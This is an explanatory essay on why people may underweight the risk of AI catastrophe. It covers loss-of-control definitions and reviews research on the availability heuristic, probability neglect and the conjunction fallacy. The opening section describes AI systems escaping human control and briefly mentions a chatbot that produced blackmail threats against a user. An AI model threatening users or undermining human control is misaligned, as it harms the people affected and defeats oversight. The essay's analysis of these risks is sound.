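# Probability neglect and the missing precedent for AI catastrophe

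## What does it mean to give a risk too little weight?

To underweight a risk is to let it influence a decision less than its probability and size warrant. Eliezer Yudkowsky, in *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgement of global risks*, cites people who refuse flood insurance even at heavily subsidised prices. He suggests that people may also underestimate the risk of human extinction, because humanity has never experienced an extinction event. A catastrophe caused by artificial intelligence (AI) systems has never happened either. Some experts take that possibility seriously and others think it implausible, but neither group has past cases to count. Showing that people or governments neglect the risk therefore requires first establishing how much weight it deserves.

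### A catastrophe without a precedent

An AI catastrophe is an event in which AI systems cause death or loss of human control on an unprecedented scale, up to human extinction. Policymakers most often discuss loss of control. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review of the evidence, describes this as one or more general-purpose AI systems operating outside anyone's control, where regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. The concern goes back to founders of computing such as Alan Turing and Norbert Wiener. For it to happen, AI systems would have to be able to undermine human control and tend to use that ability, and people would have to deploy them where they have the access to do harm. The report distinguishes these scenarios from the misbehaviour of existing systems, such as a chatbot that produced blackmail threats against a user.

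"Loss of control" has no agreed definition. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, compared official and academic definitions and found that they differ on how capable the AI must be and on whether humans could ever recover control. They propose sorting scenarios by severity (how many people suffer, and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to stop the harm). They call harm that people can contain fairly easily "deviation". "Bounded loss of control" does great damage, but people can still contain it, though this may be very difficult. "Strict loss of control" is permanent and maximally severe, as in human extinction. An AI catastrophe, as defined above, covers the strict cases and the worst bounded ones. It also covers permanent disempowerment, in which people survive but lose for good any real influence over events. Stix and colleagues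 leave this outcome out of their scheme because it is so uncertain.

An estimate of AI risk depends on the outcome and the time span it covers. Someone can consistently put the chance of an AI disaster at 10% and the chance of human extinction through AI at 1%. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) separates recoverable catastrophe, irreversible collapse of civilisation, permanent disempowerment and extinction, and warns that estimates for different outcomes or time spans cannot be combined directly.

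A precedent is a past event of the same kind and comparable scale that people can recall or count. Rare disasters tend to lack recent precedents, but *High impact low probability events* (McMillan, Pescaroli and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on such disasters, notes that they may still have older or geographically distant ones, as a great volcanic eruption does. An AI catastrophe lacks even those. Yudkowsky mentions the eruption of Toba, around 73,000 BCE, which may have left only a few thousand humans alive, but nobody recorded or remembers it, and we can learn little about machines from a volcano. People also tend to estimate a probability by counting how often something has happened before, and for human extinction that count is zero as long as anyone is alive to count. *Global policymakers and catastrophic risk* connects this habit with a failure to give due weight to outcomes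 in which humanity no longer exists.

### Expected loss

The usual way to compare a rare, huge harm with a common, small one is to work out the expected loss of each, which is the probability of the harm multiplied by its size:

expected loss = probability × size of the harm

Lundgren and Stefánsson (2020), in *Against the De Minimis Principle*, use the word "risk" for exactly this product.

An imaginary country faces two hazards. Floods kill 200 people every year. The other hazard is a disaster that has a 1 in 1,000 chance of striking in any given year and would kill a million people.

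| Hazard | Yearly probability | Deaths if it happens | Expected deaths per year | Expected deaths if the small probability becomes zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Floods | 1 | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| Large disaster | 1/1,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 0 |

The large disaster has five times the expected loss of the floods, though it kills nobody in 999 years out of 1,000. Suppose the government can afford only one of two equally priced programmes. Flood defences would halve flood deaths, saving 100 lives a year. The other programme would cut the chance of the large disaster by a fifth, from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 1,250, saving an expected 200 lives a year. On these figures, the government should choose the second programme.

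If an official treats 1 in 1,000 as zero, the order reverses. The expected loss from the large disaster becomes zero, so the programme against it appears to save no one and the money goes to flood defences. The size of the disaster also stops mattering, since zero times a million deaths equals zero times eight billion. Experience is unlikely to correct the official. The chance that fifty years pass without the disaster is about 95%, so someone who ignored it for a whole career would most probably appear to have been right.

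Yudkowsky gives a smaller example, a financial instrument that earns $10 with 98% probability and loses $1,000 with 2% probability. The average result is a loss of $10.20 (0.98 × $10 minus 0.02 × $1,000), but the instrument looks like a steady winner to an investor who disregards the 2%.

Cruder methods go wrong even when nobody rounds a small probability to zero. Many organisations place hazards on a grid of likelihood against impact. Suppose an official scores both from 1 to 5 and multiplies them. If the floods get 5 for likelihood and 1 for impact, and the large disaster gets 1 for likelihood and 5 for impact, both score 5. McMillan and colleagues warn that a simple combined rating can misclassify hazards in this way, putting a rare event with enormous consequences level with a frequent minor one.

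### Too little by what standard?

Saying that people give a risk "too little" weight requires a benchmark, and the most common one is expected loss. In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) measure public opinion against the more general benchmark of expected value, which multiplies the value of each possible outcome of an action by its likelihood and adds up the results. They acknowledge alternatives, which are also defensible. Some theories of choice allow a decision-maker to be averse to risk and so give the worst outcomes extra weight. Some versions of the precautionary principle hold that no amount of ordinary benefit can offset a catastrophe. By either standard, a government that followed expected loss might still be doing too little.

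On the *de minimis* view, a decision-maker may ignore a risk once it is small enough, and some proponents define "small enough" by probability alone, however great the harm. Lundgren and Stefánsson argue against them. Suppose a chemical gives each person exposed to it a one-in-a-million chance of death, and a town of 1,000 people ignores the risk. If 5,000 such towns do the same, five million people are exposed and someone will almost certainly die, although every town followed the rule correctly. Applying the rule to the whole population over time would avoid this, but it would require forecasting every other risk those people will face, which no real regulator can do. The example concerns many separate deaths, not one worldwide event, but a similar problem arises if one divides a risk by years. A yearly chance of 1 in 10,000 may look negligible, but it comes to about 1% over a century.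 The objection seems strong against any fixed cut-off, but it does not show that a busy official must investigate every remote possibility, and it leaves open how to handle a probability that nobody can estimate well.

That last problem is the acute one for AI. In the invented country everyone knew that the chance was 1 in 1,000. For an AI catastrophe the probability is itself in dispute: according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, some experts find outcomes as extreme as extinction plausible, while others expect that AI will never acquire the necessary capabilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. Suppose one person puts the chance of extinction through AI this century at one in a million and another puts it at one in ten. With about eight billion people alive, the first figure gives an expected loss of 8,000 lives over the century and the second gives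 800 million. A budget that is generous on the first estimate is absurdly small on the second. (People also disagree about the size of the loss, since some moral theories count the future generations who would never live and others do not.)

One way to avoid part of the dispute is to judge people by their own estimates. By this test, a minister who puts the chance of catastrophe at 5% gives it too little weight if they do less than a 5% chance warrants. The test measures only consistency, so a person can pass it while being badly wrong about the probability. It also assumes that the person's estimate is stable. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that during a talk and discussion at Harvard University, the audience's median estimate of existential risk from advanced AI "developed unimpeded" rose from 50% to 70%. The estimates of people least familiar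 with the subject moved most. The audience chose to attend, so it is not a representative sample of the public, and it is reasonable to change one's mind after hearing arguments. Still, estimates that can move by 20 percentage points at one event are an imprecise benchmark for judging whether people act consistently with their beliefs.

### Belief, worry and action

Researchers use at least three measures of how seriously someone takes a risk. They ask how likely the person thinks it is, ask how worried the person feels, or look at what the person does about it, such as spending money or passing a law. Someone can score high on one measure and low on another, so none of them is a reliable substitute for the others.

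Worry and judged probability are separate even within a single questionnaire. *Question Order Effects in Multidimensional Risk Perception Measurement* (Meier and Song, 2025) describes a scale that asks separately about the chance of meeting a hazard, the chance of being harmed by it, the severity of that harm and the feelings it arouses. In earlier tests of the scale, how risky people found something overall followed severity and feeling more closely than either kind of probability. Meier and Song then varied the order of the questions for 1,352 people. Answers about severity and feeling shifted towards the probability answers when the probability questions came first, but the order did not affect the probability answers. A survey's finding about worry can therefore depend slightly on the questions that came before it.

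Polls on AI often measure only worry. In Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a national poll of American adults released in September, 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. That figure doesn't show how probable they think this is, since a person can be very concerned about a 1% chance. In the same poll, 86% supported requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards, even if that slowed development. Supporting a policy is closer to action than worrying is, but telling a pollster you support it requires no sacrifice.

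People who are concerned about AI don't always favour restraint, either. *Beyond Killer Robots*, a nine-country survey published in 2026, found that people who saw more risk in AI gave more support to its military use, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted. The paper offers a few possible reasons. Some respondents may worry about AI because they think it is powerful, and want that power on their own side. Others may have called AI risky only to mean that it is important.

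Coleman and colleagues show the gap between belief and priority most clearly, though they asked about human extinction from any cause, not only AI. Their median American respondent put the chance of extinction this century at 5%, but thought it would have to reach 30% before prevention became society's very highest priority. When a second American sample ranked eight issues, extinction came sixth on average, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order.

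Respondents' answers depended heavily on how the researchers asked the question. In the first American sample, 63% agreed that reducing extinction risk should be the very highest priority of governments and society. Yet 71% said the probability of extinction would have to be higher than their own estimate to justify making it the highest priority, which implies that it should not be. At least a third of the sample must have given both answers. Respondents also guessed that the world spends 2% of its income on reducing extinction risks and thought it should spend 11% (both medians). This implies that they think the world does too little, though the 2% is their impression, not a measurement.

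Coleman and colleagues also tried to close the gap. In one experiment, they first asked people to consider a threat to a city of one million, so that the larger stakes of extinction would stand out. The median probability of extinction that people required before making its prevention the top priority fell from 20% to 9.5%, but their preferences between extinction prevention and other causes barely changed. In another, 10 to 15 minutes of training in expected value barely changed either the required probability or the preferences, and lowered the median estimate of the probability of extinction from 12% to 5%. People's stated priorities do not seem to follow simply from their stated probabilities. This doesn't prove that they underweight the risk, because expected value applies to actions. Someone may rank healthcare first because a hospital reliably saves lives, while nobody can say with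 confidence how much a given sum would change the chance of extinction. Respondents may also feel a stronger duty to people who are suffering now.

Governments can also recognize a risk without preparing enough for it. McMillan and colleagues find that national risk registers increasingly list rare, extreme events, while preparation and training for them remain limited. An entry in a register is evidence that officials believe an event could happen, but only weak evidence that they have done much about it.

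### Three proposed mechanisms

Psychologists have proposed several reasons why the weight people give a risk differs from its expected loss, and three of them come up often in discussions of unprecedented dangers.

The availability heuristic is the habit of judging how likely something is by how easily examples of it come to mind. *The Psychology of Existential Risk* reports the argument that this habit leads people to neglect new kinds of risk. Probability neglect means reacting to how bad an outcome is while barely responding to how likely it is. *Ethical dilemmas are really important to potential adopters of autonomous vehicles* traces the term to the legal scholar Cass Sunstein. Rounding to zero means treating a small probability as if it were zero. *Behavioral biases and heuristics in perceptions of COVID‐19 risks and prevention decisions* describes how people who do this stop considering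 the consequences once the probability falls below their threshold of concern.

People sometimes use "probability neglect" for two different errors, which can push in opposite directions. Someone who pictures a terrible outcome vividly and ignores the odds will give a remote danger too much weight, while someone who rounds the odds down to zero will give it none. Research on flooding contains both patterns. *Kahneman's Insights for Climate Risks* cites one study in which people in Switzerland generally gave small flood probabilities too much weight, and another in which people in the Netherlands, where the probabilities were very low, could give them too little. Knowing that a probability is low is therefore not enough to predict which error people will make.

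## Why do remembered examples shape judgments of risk?

A driver who passes an overturned car tends to think an accident more likely for a while afterwards, although one wreck hardly changes the odds. Tversky and Kahneman (1973) used this case in *Availability* to illustrate the availability heuristic. On their account, people judge how common or probable something is by how easily they can recall or imagine instances of it. They do not have to finish recalling or imagining them, because a sense of how easy it would be is enough.

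Judging risk by how easily examples come to mind usually works, since common things are easier to recall than rare ones. It fails when something other than frequency affects how easily they come to mind. People can't recall examples of a disaster that has never happened, so this shortcut seems to imply that they will think it improbable.

### Ease or number?

In one experiment, Tversky and Kahneman asked 152 people whether each of five letters (K, L, N, R and V) appears more often as the first or the third letter of English words. All five are more common as the third letter. But words that start with K are easier to think of than words with K as the third letter, and 105 of the 152 people chose the first position for most of the letters. The median guess was that each letter came first twice as often as third.

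Participants may have simply assumed that consonants are more common in first place than in third, rather than recalling examples. That assumption is right for most consonants. The word count that Tversky and Kahneman used shows only eight exceptions, but all five consonants they tested were among them.

Another of their experiments avoids this problem. They played people a recorded list of 39 names, containing either 19 famous women and 20 less famous men or 19 famous men and 20 less famous women. Of the 99 people who judged whether the list had more men or more women, 80 wrongly chose the sex with the famous names. A separate group wrote down the names they could remember, and recalled on average 12.3 of the 19 famous names and 8.4 of the 20 less famous ones.

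Listeners may have judged by how easily the famous names came to mind, or they may have remembered more of them and gone by the number. Schwarz, Bless and colleagues (1991) tested these two explanations in *Ease of Retrieval as Information*. They asked 40 students to describe either six or twelve occasions on which they had behaved assertively, and then to rate their assertiveness out of 10. Six examples are fairly easy to produce, but twelve are hard. If people went by number, those with twelve examples should have felt more assertive, but they rated themselves lower, at 5.2 against 6.3. Students who described *unassertive* behaviour rated themselves as more assertive after twelve examples (6.2) than after six (5.2). The result fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance, but a second experiment with 158 students produced the same pattern and was statistically significant.

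Winkielman, Schwarz and Belli (1998) describe a third experiment, in which distracting music played while people tried to remember examples of their own assertiveness. These people rated themselves as more assertive after recalling twelve examples than after six. They could blame the music for the difficulty of remembering, so they judged themselves by the number of examples instead.

Later attempts to repeat the finding have had mixed results. Replication Index's blog post *Why Are Ease of Retrieval Effects so Hard to Replicate?* (2021) describes a project that repeated 12 experiments on a large, nationally representative sample. Only the assertiveness experiment failed. Weingarten and Hutchinson (2017), in *Does Ease Mediate the Ease-of-Retrieval Effect?*, pooled 263 studies and found a medium-sized effect on average, though journals' preference for positive results may have inflated it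 by up to a third. People's sense of how easy the task felt accounted for only a third to a half of the effect. Ease of recall probably influences judgment, but less than the textbook version suggests.

If the effect is real, someone trying to warn the public about a disaster might make it seem less likely by asking people to think of a dozen ways it could happen than by asking for two or three, because the longer list is hard to finish.

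### Causes of death and the news

Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues, in *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events* (1978), showed 111 students and 77 members of the League of Women Voters, a civic organisation, pairs of causes of death and asked which killed more Americans. Strokes killed 85% more people than all accidents combined, but only 20% of the students and 23% of the League members chose strokes. Most of the students also thought that tornadoes killed more people than asthma, though asthma killed about 20 times as many.

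In another experiment, Lichtenstein and colleagues asked 74 people to estimate yearly deaths from each of 41 causes. To give them a sense of scale, the researchers told some that road accidents killed 50,000 people a year and the others that electrocution killed 1,000. The table shows the average estimates for seven of the causes, using geometric means to limit the influence of a few enormous guesses.

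| Cause of death | Actual deaths per year | Estimate, group told about road deaths | Estimate, group told about electrocutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallpox | 0 | 88 | 37 |
| Tornado | 90 | 688 | 463 |
| Flood | 205 | 863 | 627 |
| Asthma | 1,886 | 769 | 333 |
| Homicide | 18,860 | 8,441 | 3,691 |
| Diabetes | 38,950 | 2,138 | 1,019 |
| Stroke | 209,100 | 10,668 | 4,737 |

Lichtenstein and colleagues found that people overestimated rare causes of death and underestimated common ones. Part of that pattern is to be expected, because a guess about a very small number can be too high by much more than it can be too low. But people also gave higher estimates for floods, tornadoes and homicides, and lower ones for asthma and diabetes, than the overall pattern would predict. The researchers suggested that this happened because sensational deaths are easier to remember and imagine.

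The smallpox row is directly relevant to dangers without recent cases. Nobody in the United States had died of smallpox since 1949, yet people still guessed that it killed dozens every year. Unlike an AI catastrophe, however, smallpox has a long and terrible history.

Newspapers looked like an obvious source of the errors. Combs and Slovic (1979) compared the deaths that two newspapers reported with the deaths that actually occurred. Seenthis' *Charting Death* quotes their finding that the papers carried about three times as many articles on homicides as on all diseases. By the figures of Lichtenstein and colleagues, disease killed about 92 times as many Americans as homicide did. Yudkowsky cites the same research for strong correlations, of 0.85 and 0.89, between selective reporting and people's errors. FlowingData's *mortality in the news vs what we usually die from* (2025) describes a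 comparison by Our World in Data, which found that the *New York Times*, the *Washington Post* and Fox News still gave homicide and drug overdoses heavy coverage, and cancer and heart disease relatively little.

It is much less certain that the coverage distorts what people believe. *The perception of dramatic risks* (Pachur, 2024) reanalysed the 1978 data together with two later studies of the same causes of death, one German and one Swiss. The three datasets together gave very strong evidence that the media overrepresent dramatic deaths. But people overestimated dramatic causes relative to undramatic ones only in the 1978 data, and across all three datasets the evidence favoured no such difference by about seven to one. People's estimates did follow the number of cases they could recall among their relatives, friends and acquaintances.

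The reanalysis covers only three datasets, and Pachur compared the rank order of the causes, which can miss errors of size. It also does not refute the availability heuristic, since people still seem to judge by examples. It suggests that they trust some examples more than others and discount what they know only from the news. Participants estimated numbers of deaths, so the results don't show whether the news changes how much people worry. Still, the finding gives some reason to doubt that publicity can make up for a missing precedent, since nobody has an acquaintance who died in an unprecedented disaster.

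### Floods that people have seen

People who live with a hazard know that it occurs, but they may underestimate how bad it can get if the examples they remember are too small. The geographer Robert Kates studied how people manage flood plains and concluded in 1962 that they were "very much prisoners of their experience". In the passage that Tversky and Kahneman quote, he wrote that the largest recent flood seemed to limit the size of the losses that managers thought they should worry about. Kates attributed much of the difficulty of flood control to people's inability to imagine floods unlike any that had happened.

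Protection from a hazard can worsen people's judgment of its risk. Yudkowsky cites research from 1978 on dams and levees, which reduce the number of floods and so seem to give people a false sense of security. People then take fewer precautions, and the rare flood that gets through causes so much more damage that average yearly damage goes up.

Kates drew on what people said and planned, while Gallagher (2013), in *Learning about an Infrequent Event*, used records of flood insurance purchases across the United States. In the year after a large regional flood, flooded communities had 9% more policies per person than in the year before it. The increase then shrank steadily, and after nine years Gallagher could no longer distinguish it from zero. When another flood hit the same community, the same rise and fall followed.

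Homeowners had little reason to learn so much from a single flood. Most communities had decades of flood records and public maps of the areas at risk, and the price of insurance did not go up after a flood. Gallagher simulated homeowners who updated their beliefs using fifty years of flood history. Unlike the simulated homeowners, real ones acted as though recent floods counted for much more than earlier ones. Insurance purchases also rose by almost the same amount whether a flood caused a lot of damage or a little, so homeowners did not seem to be learning how costly a flood could be.

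Gallagher could not tell whether people forgot or moved away. Newcomers may not know about a flood that happened before they arrived, and insurance take-up fell back faster in growing communities than in shrinking ones. But counties that many people moved into did not differ significantly from the rest. Either way, fewer people in the area remember the flood as the years pass.

Television also increased insurance purchases in communities that had escaped a flood but received the same local stations as flooded ones. The increase was about a third as large as in the flooded communities. Distance from the flooded community made no difference, nor did similarity to its flood history. This seems to conflict with Pachur's finding about the news, but buying insurance is different from estimating how many people die. A news report may worry viewers, or remind them that flood insurance exists, without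 changing their view of the odds.

None of this proves that people buy too little insurance in ordinary years. Yudkowsky describes flood cover as heavily subsidised, but Gallagher notes that most homeowners pay 30 to 40% more than their expected damage, to cover the cost of running the programme. Refusing such a policy can be reasonable by the standard of expected loss. But people have no good reason to buy a policy one year and drop it a few years later if neither the risk nor the price has changed.

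### Can imagination stand in for memory?

Tversky and Kahneman suggested that people can judge how likely an event is without remembering a similar case. When an event seems unique, they thought, people try to construct a story that leads to it from the present situation. The event seems impossible or very unlikely if no reasonable story comes to mind, and probable if several do or if one is especially compelling. They were speculating and had no experiment to support this.

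Carroll (1978), in *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, asked some people to imagine Jimmy Carter winning the coming American presidential election and others to imagine Gerald Ford winning. People tended to think the result they had imagined was more likely. The election had not happened yet, so they could not have been remembering either result.

But trying to imagine something can apparently make it seem less likely if it is hard to picture. In *Imagining Can Heighten or Lower the Perceived Likelihood of Contracting a Disease*, Sherman, Cialdini and colleagues (1985) told students about an invented illness. Some read about symptoms that are easy to imagine, such as headaches and aching muscles, and others about symptoms that are hard to imagine, such as an inflamed liver. Students who imagined having the easy symptoms thought they were more likely to catch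 the disease. Those who tried to imagine the hard ones thought they were less likely to catch it than students who had only read the description.

This is the closest experimental parallel to a danger that people find hard to imagine, but the students were judging an illness, which is a familiar kind of event even when its symptoms are strange. Both experiments also asked people to judge likelihood soon after a short exercise, and neither shows that the change lasted or that anyone took precautions.

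### When detail makes a story convincing

A story usually becomes easier to believe as it gains detail, but it cannot become more probable. If A and B are two events, the chance that both happen can never exceed the chance that A happens:

P(A and B) ≤ P(A)

Breaking this rule is known as the conjunction fallacy. Yudkowsky describes the best-known demonstration, by Tversky and Kahneman, in which 88 students read about Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who cared about social justice. Of these students, 89% ranked "bank teller and active in the feminist movement" as more probable than "bank teller". That ranking cannot be right, because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller.

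One objection is that the students read "bank teller" as "bank teller who is *not* a feminist". Another of their experiments rules this out. A die had four green faces and two red ones, and 125 students chose a sequence of colours to bet on. They would win $25 if their sequence came up somewhere in 20 rolls. Two of the options were:

- red, green, red, red, red
- green, red, green, red, red, red

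The longer sequence is the shorter one with an extra green at the front, so whenever it appears, the shorter one does too. Starting from any given roll, the chance of the shorter sequence is 2/243, or about 0.8%, and the chance of the longer one is 4/729, or about 0.5%. Yet 65% of the students bet on the longer sequence, with real money at stake. Yudkowsky attributes this to the longer sequence looking more like the output of a mostly green die. That is a judgment of resemblance, not of how easily examples come to mind, so the conjunction fallacy is not simply a case of the availability heuristic.

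The conjunction fallacy affects predictions because an added detail often supplies a reason for the predicted event. Tversky and Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. A second group judged the chance of both a Soviet invasion of Poland and a suspension of relations. The second group gave significantly higher probabilities, although an invasion was only one of the ways relations could have broken down.

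Something similar can happen when people price insurance. In a 1993 study that Yudkowsky cites, business students about to travel to Bangkok said how much they would pay for terrorism insurance. One group would pay an average of $17.19 to cover the flight home, a second $13.90 to cover both flights, and a third $7.44 to cover the entire trip. The students valued the broadest policy least, perhaps because a flight is easier to picture than a "trip".

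### Does a missing precedent always lower the estimate?

Yudkowsky extends the argument about floods to suggest that people underestimate the risk of human extinction. People who have lived through small floods do not prepare for great ones, and humanity has so far survived every disaster it has faced. He argues by analogy and does not measure what people believe about extinction. The analogy is imperfect because people on a flood plain have smaller floods to compare with and may fail to scale them up, while it is less obvious what a smaller version of extinction would be.

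The median American in a later survey by Coleman and colleagues put the probability of extinction this century at 5%. This does not fit the simplest form of the argument, because people who judged extinction only by the cases they could recall should put its probability close to zero. The 5% estimate may still be too low, but it is too high to be explained by rounding, even though people who answer in round percentages rarely choose anything below 1%. People are probably drawing on something besides memory, such as disasters they have imagined or read about.

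If people also judge risk by what they can imagine, the availability heuristic should lead them to underestimate only the unprecedented events they cannot tell a story about, and may lead them to overestimate the others. Tversky and Kahneman expected people who dwell on a terrible outcome to think it more likely than it is. They guessed that many viewers of a film about an accidental nuclear war thought such a war more likely afterward, though no nuclear war has started by accident. People could underestimate or overestimate the risk of an AI catastrophe, since films depict some versions of it and not others.

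It also matters which part of an event a person finds easy to imagine. Someone can picture deserted cities without any idea how they came to be deserted. Tversky and Kahneman's suggestion was about the steps that lead to an event, so a vivid image of the outcome may well frighten someone without making the outcome seem probable.

The same person can overestimate one route to a disaster and underestimate the disaster as a whole. Yudkowsky points out that people tend to underestimate the chance that at least one of several things will happen. Suppose there are seven independent ways for something to go wrong, each with a 10% chance. The probability that at least one of them happens is

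1 − 0.9⁷ ≈ 52%

which is higher than most people would guess. Extinction is an event of this kind, since it could come about in many ways, including some that nobody has thought of. A detailed account of one way is more convincing than a vague statement that *something* might go wrong, even though the vague statement is more likely to be true.

Detailed stories can also reassure people. If a technology is safe only if five independent safeguards all hold, and each has a 90% chance of holding, the chance that all five hold is about 59%. Yudkowsky warns that a list of specific safeguards can still make people feel safer, because each item makes the story more complete.

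The availability heuristic is hard to refute for unprecedented events, because one can explain a low estimate by saying that people found the event hard to imagine, and a high one by saying that they found it easy. A fair test would have to measure ease separately. One group could rate how easily they can imagine ways that each of several unprecedented disasters could happen, while another group estimates the probabilities. If the heuristic is right, the disasters that the first group found hardest to imagine should get the lowest estimates from the second, even among disasters that experts consider equally likely.

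Even a successful test would explain only what people believe, not the gap that Coleman and colleagues found between belief and priority.

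## What happens to probabilities when an outcome is vivid, and when it is not?

After a plane crash, some people take the train for a few weeks, even though they admit that flying is still very safe. *Probability Neglect* (Sunstein, 2002) argues that strong emotion makes people focus on how bad an outcome would be and give little thought to how likely it is. The availability heuristic does not explain why these people avoid flying, because they don't seem to overestimate the risk.

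Sunstein claims that when a danger frightens people, even large differences in probability affect their behaviour much less than they should, though he does not claim that people ignore probability completely. People who neglect probability may know the odds and not use them. This differs from the availability heuristic, where people may misjudge the odds because they rely on examples that come easily to mind. Outside the laboratory it is often hard to tell which is happening, but availability is the less likely explanation if people have heard the correct figure and disregarded it.

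Sunstein also uses "probability neglect" for cases where people round a small risk down to zero, treating it as "safe" and doing nothing. But the term mainly describes people reacting to a 1% chance of disaster almost as they would to a 99% chance. This explains why people overreact to unlikely dangers, but not why they overlook them. Explaining why people overlook a danger requires arguing that it doesn't arouse any feeling, and the evidence for that is much weaker.

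### Electric shocks and cash penalties

The best-known evidence comes from Rottenstreich and Hsee (2001). *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks* asked people to imagine an experiment with some chance of a short, painful but harmless electric shock, and to say how much they would pay to avoid taking part. Other people answered the same question about an experiment that might cost them $20. The table shows the median answers.

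| Outcome to avoid | Price at a 1% chance | Price at a 99% chance | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 penalty | $1 | $18 | 18 times |
| Electric shock | $7 | $10 | 1.4 times |

Zeckhauser and Sunstein (2009) report in *Overreaction to Fearsome Risks* that another group, who faced a certain shock, would have paid $19.86 to avoid it. People therefore seem to have disliked the shock about as much as losing $20. By the standard of expected loss, avoiding a 1% chance of the shock was worth about 20 cents, but people offered 35 times as much. Avoiding a 99% chance was worth almost $20, and they offered half of that.

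So neglecting probability made people overreact to the unlikely shock and underreact to the almost certain one. In *Dreadful Possibilities, Neglected Probabilities*, Zeckhauser and Sunstein (2009) also expect people to undervalue precautions against likely harms, because people who feel sure a harm will happen anyway see little point in making it less likely.

Rottenstreich and Hsee found a similar pattern with prizes. People preferred the less emotional of two prizes when they were certain to get it, but the more emotional one when the chance of winning was low. This result has not held up well. FORRT's online record of replications lists one attempt to repeat it, under the entry *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks*. That attempt, *Many Labs 2* (Klein, Vianello and colleagues, 2018), found a very small effect in the opposite direction. *Many Labs 2* did not test the shock prices, but Rottenstreich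 and Hsee explained both results by the same theory, so the failed replication is also some evidence against the shock result.

Zeckhauser and Sunstein ran their own version of the shock study with Harvard law students, who named the payment they would need to accept a shock. The experiment would go ahead if a student's price was below the experimenters', so the students had a reason to answer honestly. For a shock that day, the median price was $50 whether the shock was certain or had a 1% chance of happening. But only 12 students priced the certain shock and 23 the unlikely one, and a few very high answers raised the averages to $1,283 and $661. That difference was not statistically significant, but the study could easily have missed a real difference with groups this small.

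### Arsenic in drinking water

Sunstein also tested probability neglect on a question regulators had faced, how far to reduce arsenic in drinking water. He divided 83 law students at the University of Chicago into four groups and asked each student for the most they would pay to eliminate a cancer risk. Two groups considered a risk of 1 in 1,000,000 and two a risk of 1 in 100,000. At each risk level, one group read a plain description of the cancer, and the other read that it was gruesome and intensely painful and ate away at the internal organs. Students chose from seven amounts, from $0 to "$800 or more". Zeckhauser and Sunstein later repeated the study with 67 students at Harvard.

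| University and description | Average price, 1 in 1,000,000 | Average price, 1 in 100,000 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chicago, plain | $71 | $194 | 2.7 times |
| Chicago, vivid | $133 | $241 | 1.8 times |
| Harvard, plain | $59 | $241 | 4.1 times |
| Harvard, vivid | $212 | $250 | 1.2 times |

Judged by expected loss, eliminating a risk ten times as large should be worth about ten times as much. No group came close to that ratio, and the groups given the vivid description were furthest from it.

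The Chicago results are weak evidence that emotion made the difference. The gap between the plain and vivid conditions was not statistically significant, as Sunstein acknowledges. In dollars, the tenfold increase in risk also raised the price almost as much with the vivid description ($108) as with the plain one ($123). Students who read the vivid description may have added about $50 for a more horrible death and responded to the probability much as the others did. That explanation does not fit the Harvard results, where the same increase in risk added $182 to the price with the plain description and only $38 with the vivid one. This difference was statistically significant, although each group had no more than 20 students.

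People struggle to tell small probabilities apart even when nothing frightens them. Sunstein cites a study by Howard Kunreuther and colleagues in which people offered about the same insurance premium against risks of 1 in 100,000, 1 in 1,000,000 and 1 in 10,000,000. Most people have little idea what such a figure means when they see it alone. So emotion can't explain all the insensitivity in the arsenic study, where even the plain description included the frightening word "cancer". The shock study is more convincing evidence of emotion's effect, because anyone can tell a 1% chance from a 99% chance.

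### Risk as feelings

*Risk as Feelings* (Loewenstein, Weber and colleagues, 2001) begins its explanation of why fear responds so little to probability by distinguishing two kinds of emotion. Anticipated emotions are those people expect to have later, such as regret after a bad investment. They fit easily into a calculation of expected loss, since future regret is one more bad consequence to multiply by its probability. Anticipatory emotions are the fear, anxiety or dread that people feel while thinking about the risk.

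Loewenstein and colleagues argue that this immediate fear can differ from a person's considered judgment of the risk, and that when the two conflict, fear often determines what the person does. One reason may be that fear responds to a mental image of the outcome, and a person pictures the same electric shock whether the chance of it is 1% or 99%.

Sunstein describes experiments in which people waited for a painful shock during a countdown. Their bodies reacted more strongly when they expected a stronger shock, but the probability of getting it made no difference. In another experiment, people named the most they would pay for risky investments. Their prices varied with the probabilities of gain and loss, but the worry they reported hardly did.

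In the investment study, worry was insensitive to probability, as Loewenstein and colleagues would expect, but it did not determine what people were willing to pay, which limits their account. Sunstein points out that investments arouse little emotion in most people. Feelings may control behaviour only when they are strong. If so, we can infer little about what people will do from a survey showing that they are worried.

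Acting on fear isn't always a mistake. The train passengers may expect to spend several hours terrified on a flight, and it's reasonable to take the train to avoid that. Sunstein accepts this even when the fear is irrational.

### Do people ignore the probability or distort it?

Rottenstreich and Hsee thought that when an outcome is emotional, people still multiply its value by a decision weight (the influence that its probability has on the choice), but emotion distorts the weight. *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks* describes the curve that turns probabilities into weights as becoming more S-shaped, so a small chance counts for too much and differences between middling chances count for little.

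Pachur, Hertwig and Wolkewitz (2014), in *The Affect Gap in Risky Choice*, tested a simpler possibility, that people compare the outcomes and leave the probabilities out. They first asked students how much they would pay to avoid each of 12 side effects of a drug. Suppose a student would pay 20 Swiss francs to avoid a fever and 25 to avoid insomnia, and must choose between two drugs. One has a 15% chance of causing fever and the other a 10% chance of causing insomnia. The expected losses are:

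- fever: 0.15 × 20 = 3 francs
- insomnia: 0.10 × 25 = 2.50 francs

A student who weighs outcomes by their probability should choose the drug that risks insomnia, while one who follows the minimax rule, which ignores probability and compares only the worst outcome of each drug, should choose the drug that risks fever. Each student also chose between lotteries that replaced the side effects with losses of the same value in francs, so their choices should have matched. In the first study, students reversed their preference 46% of the time.

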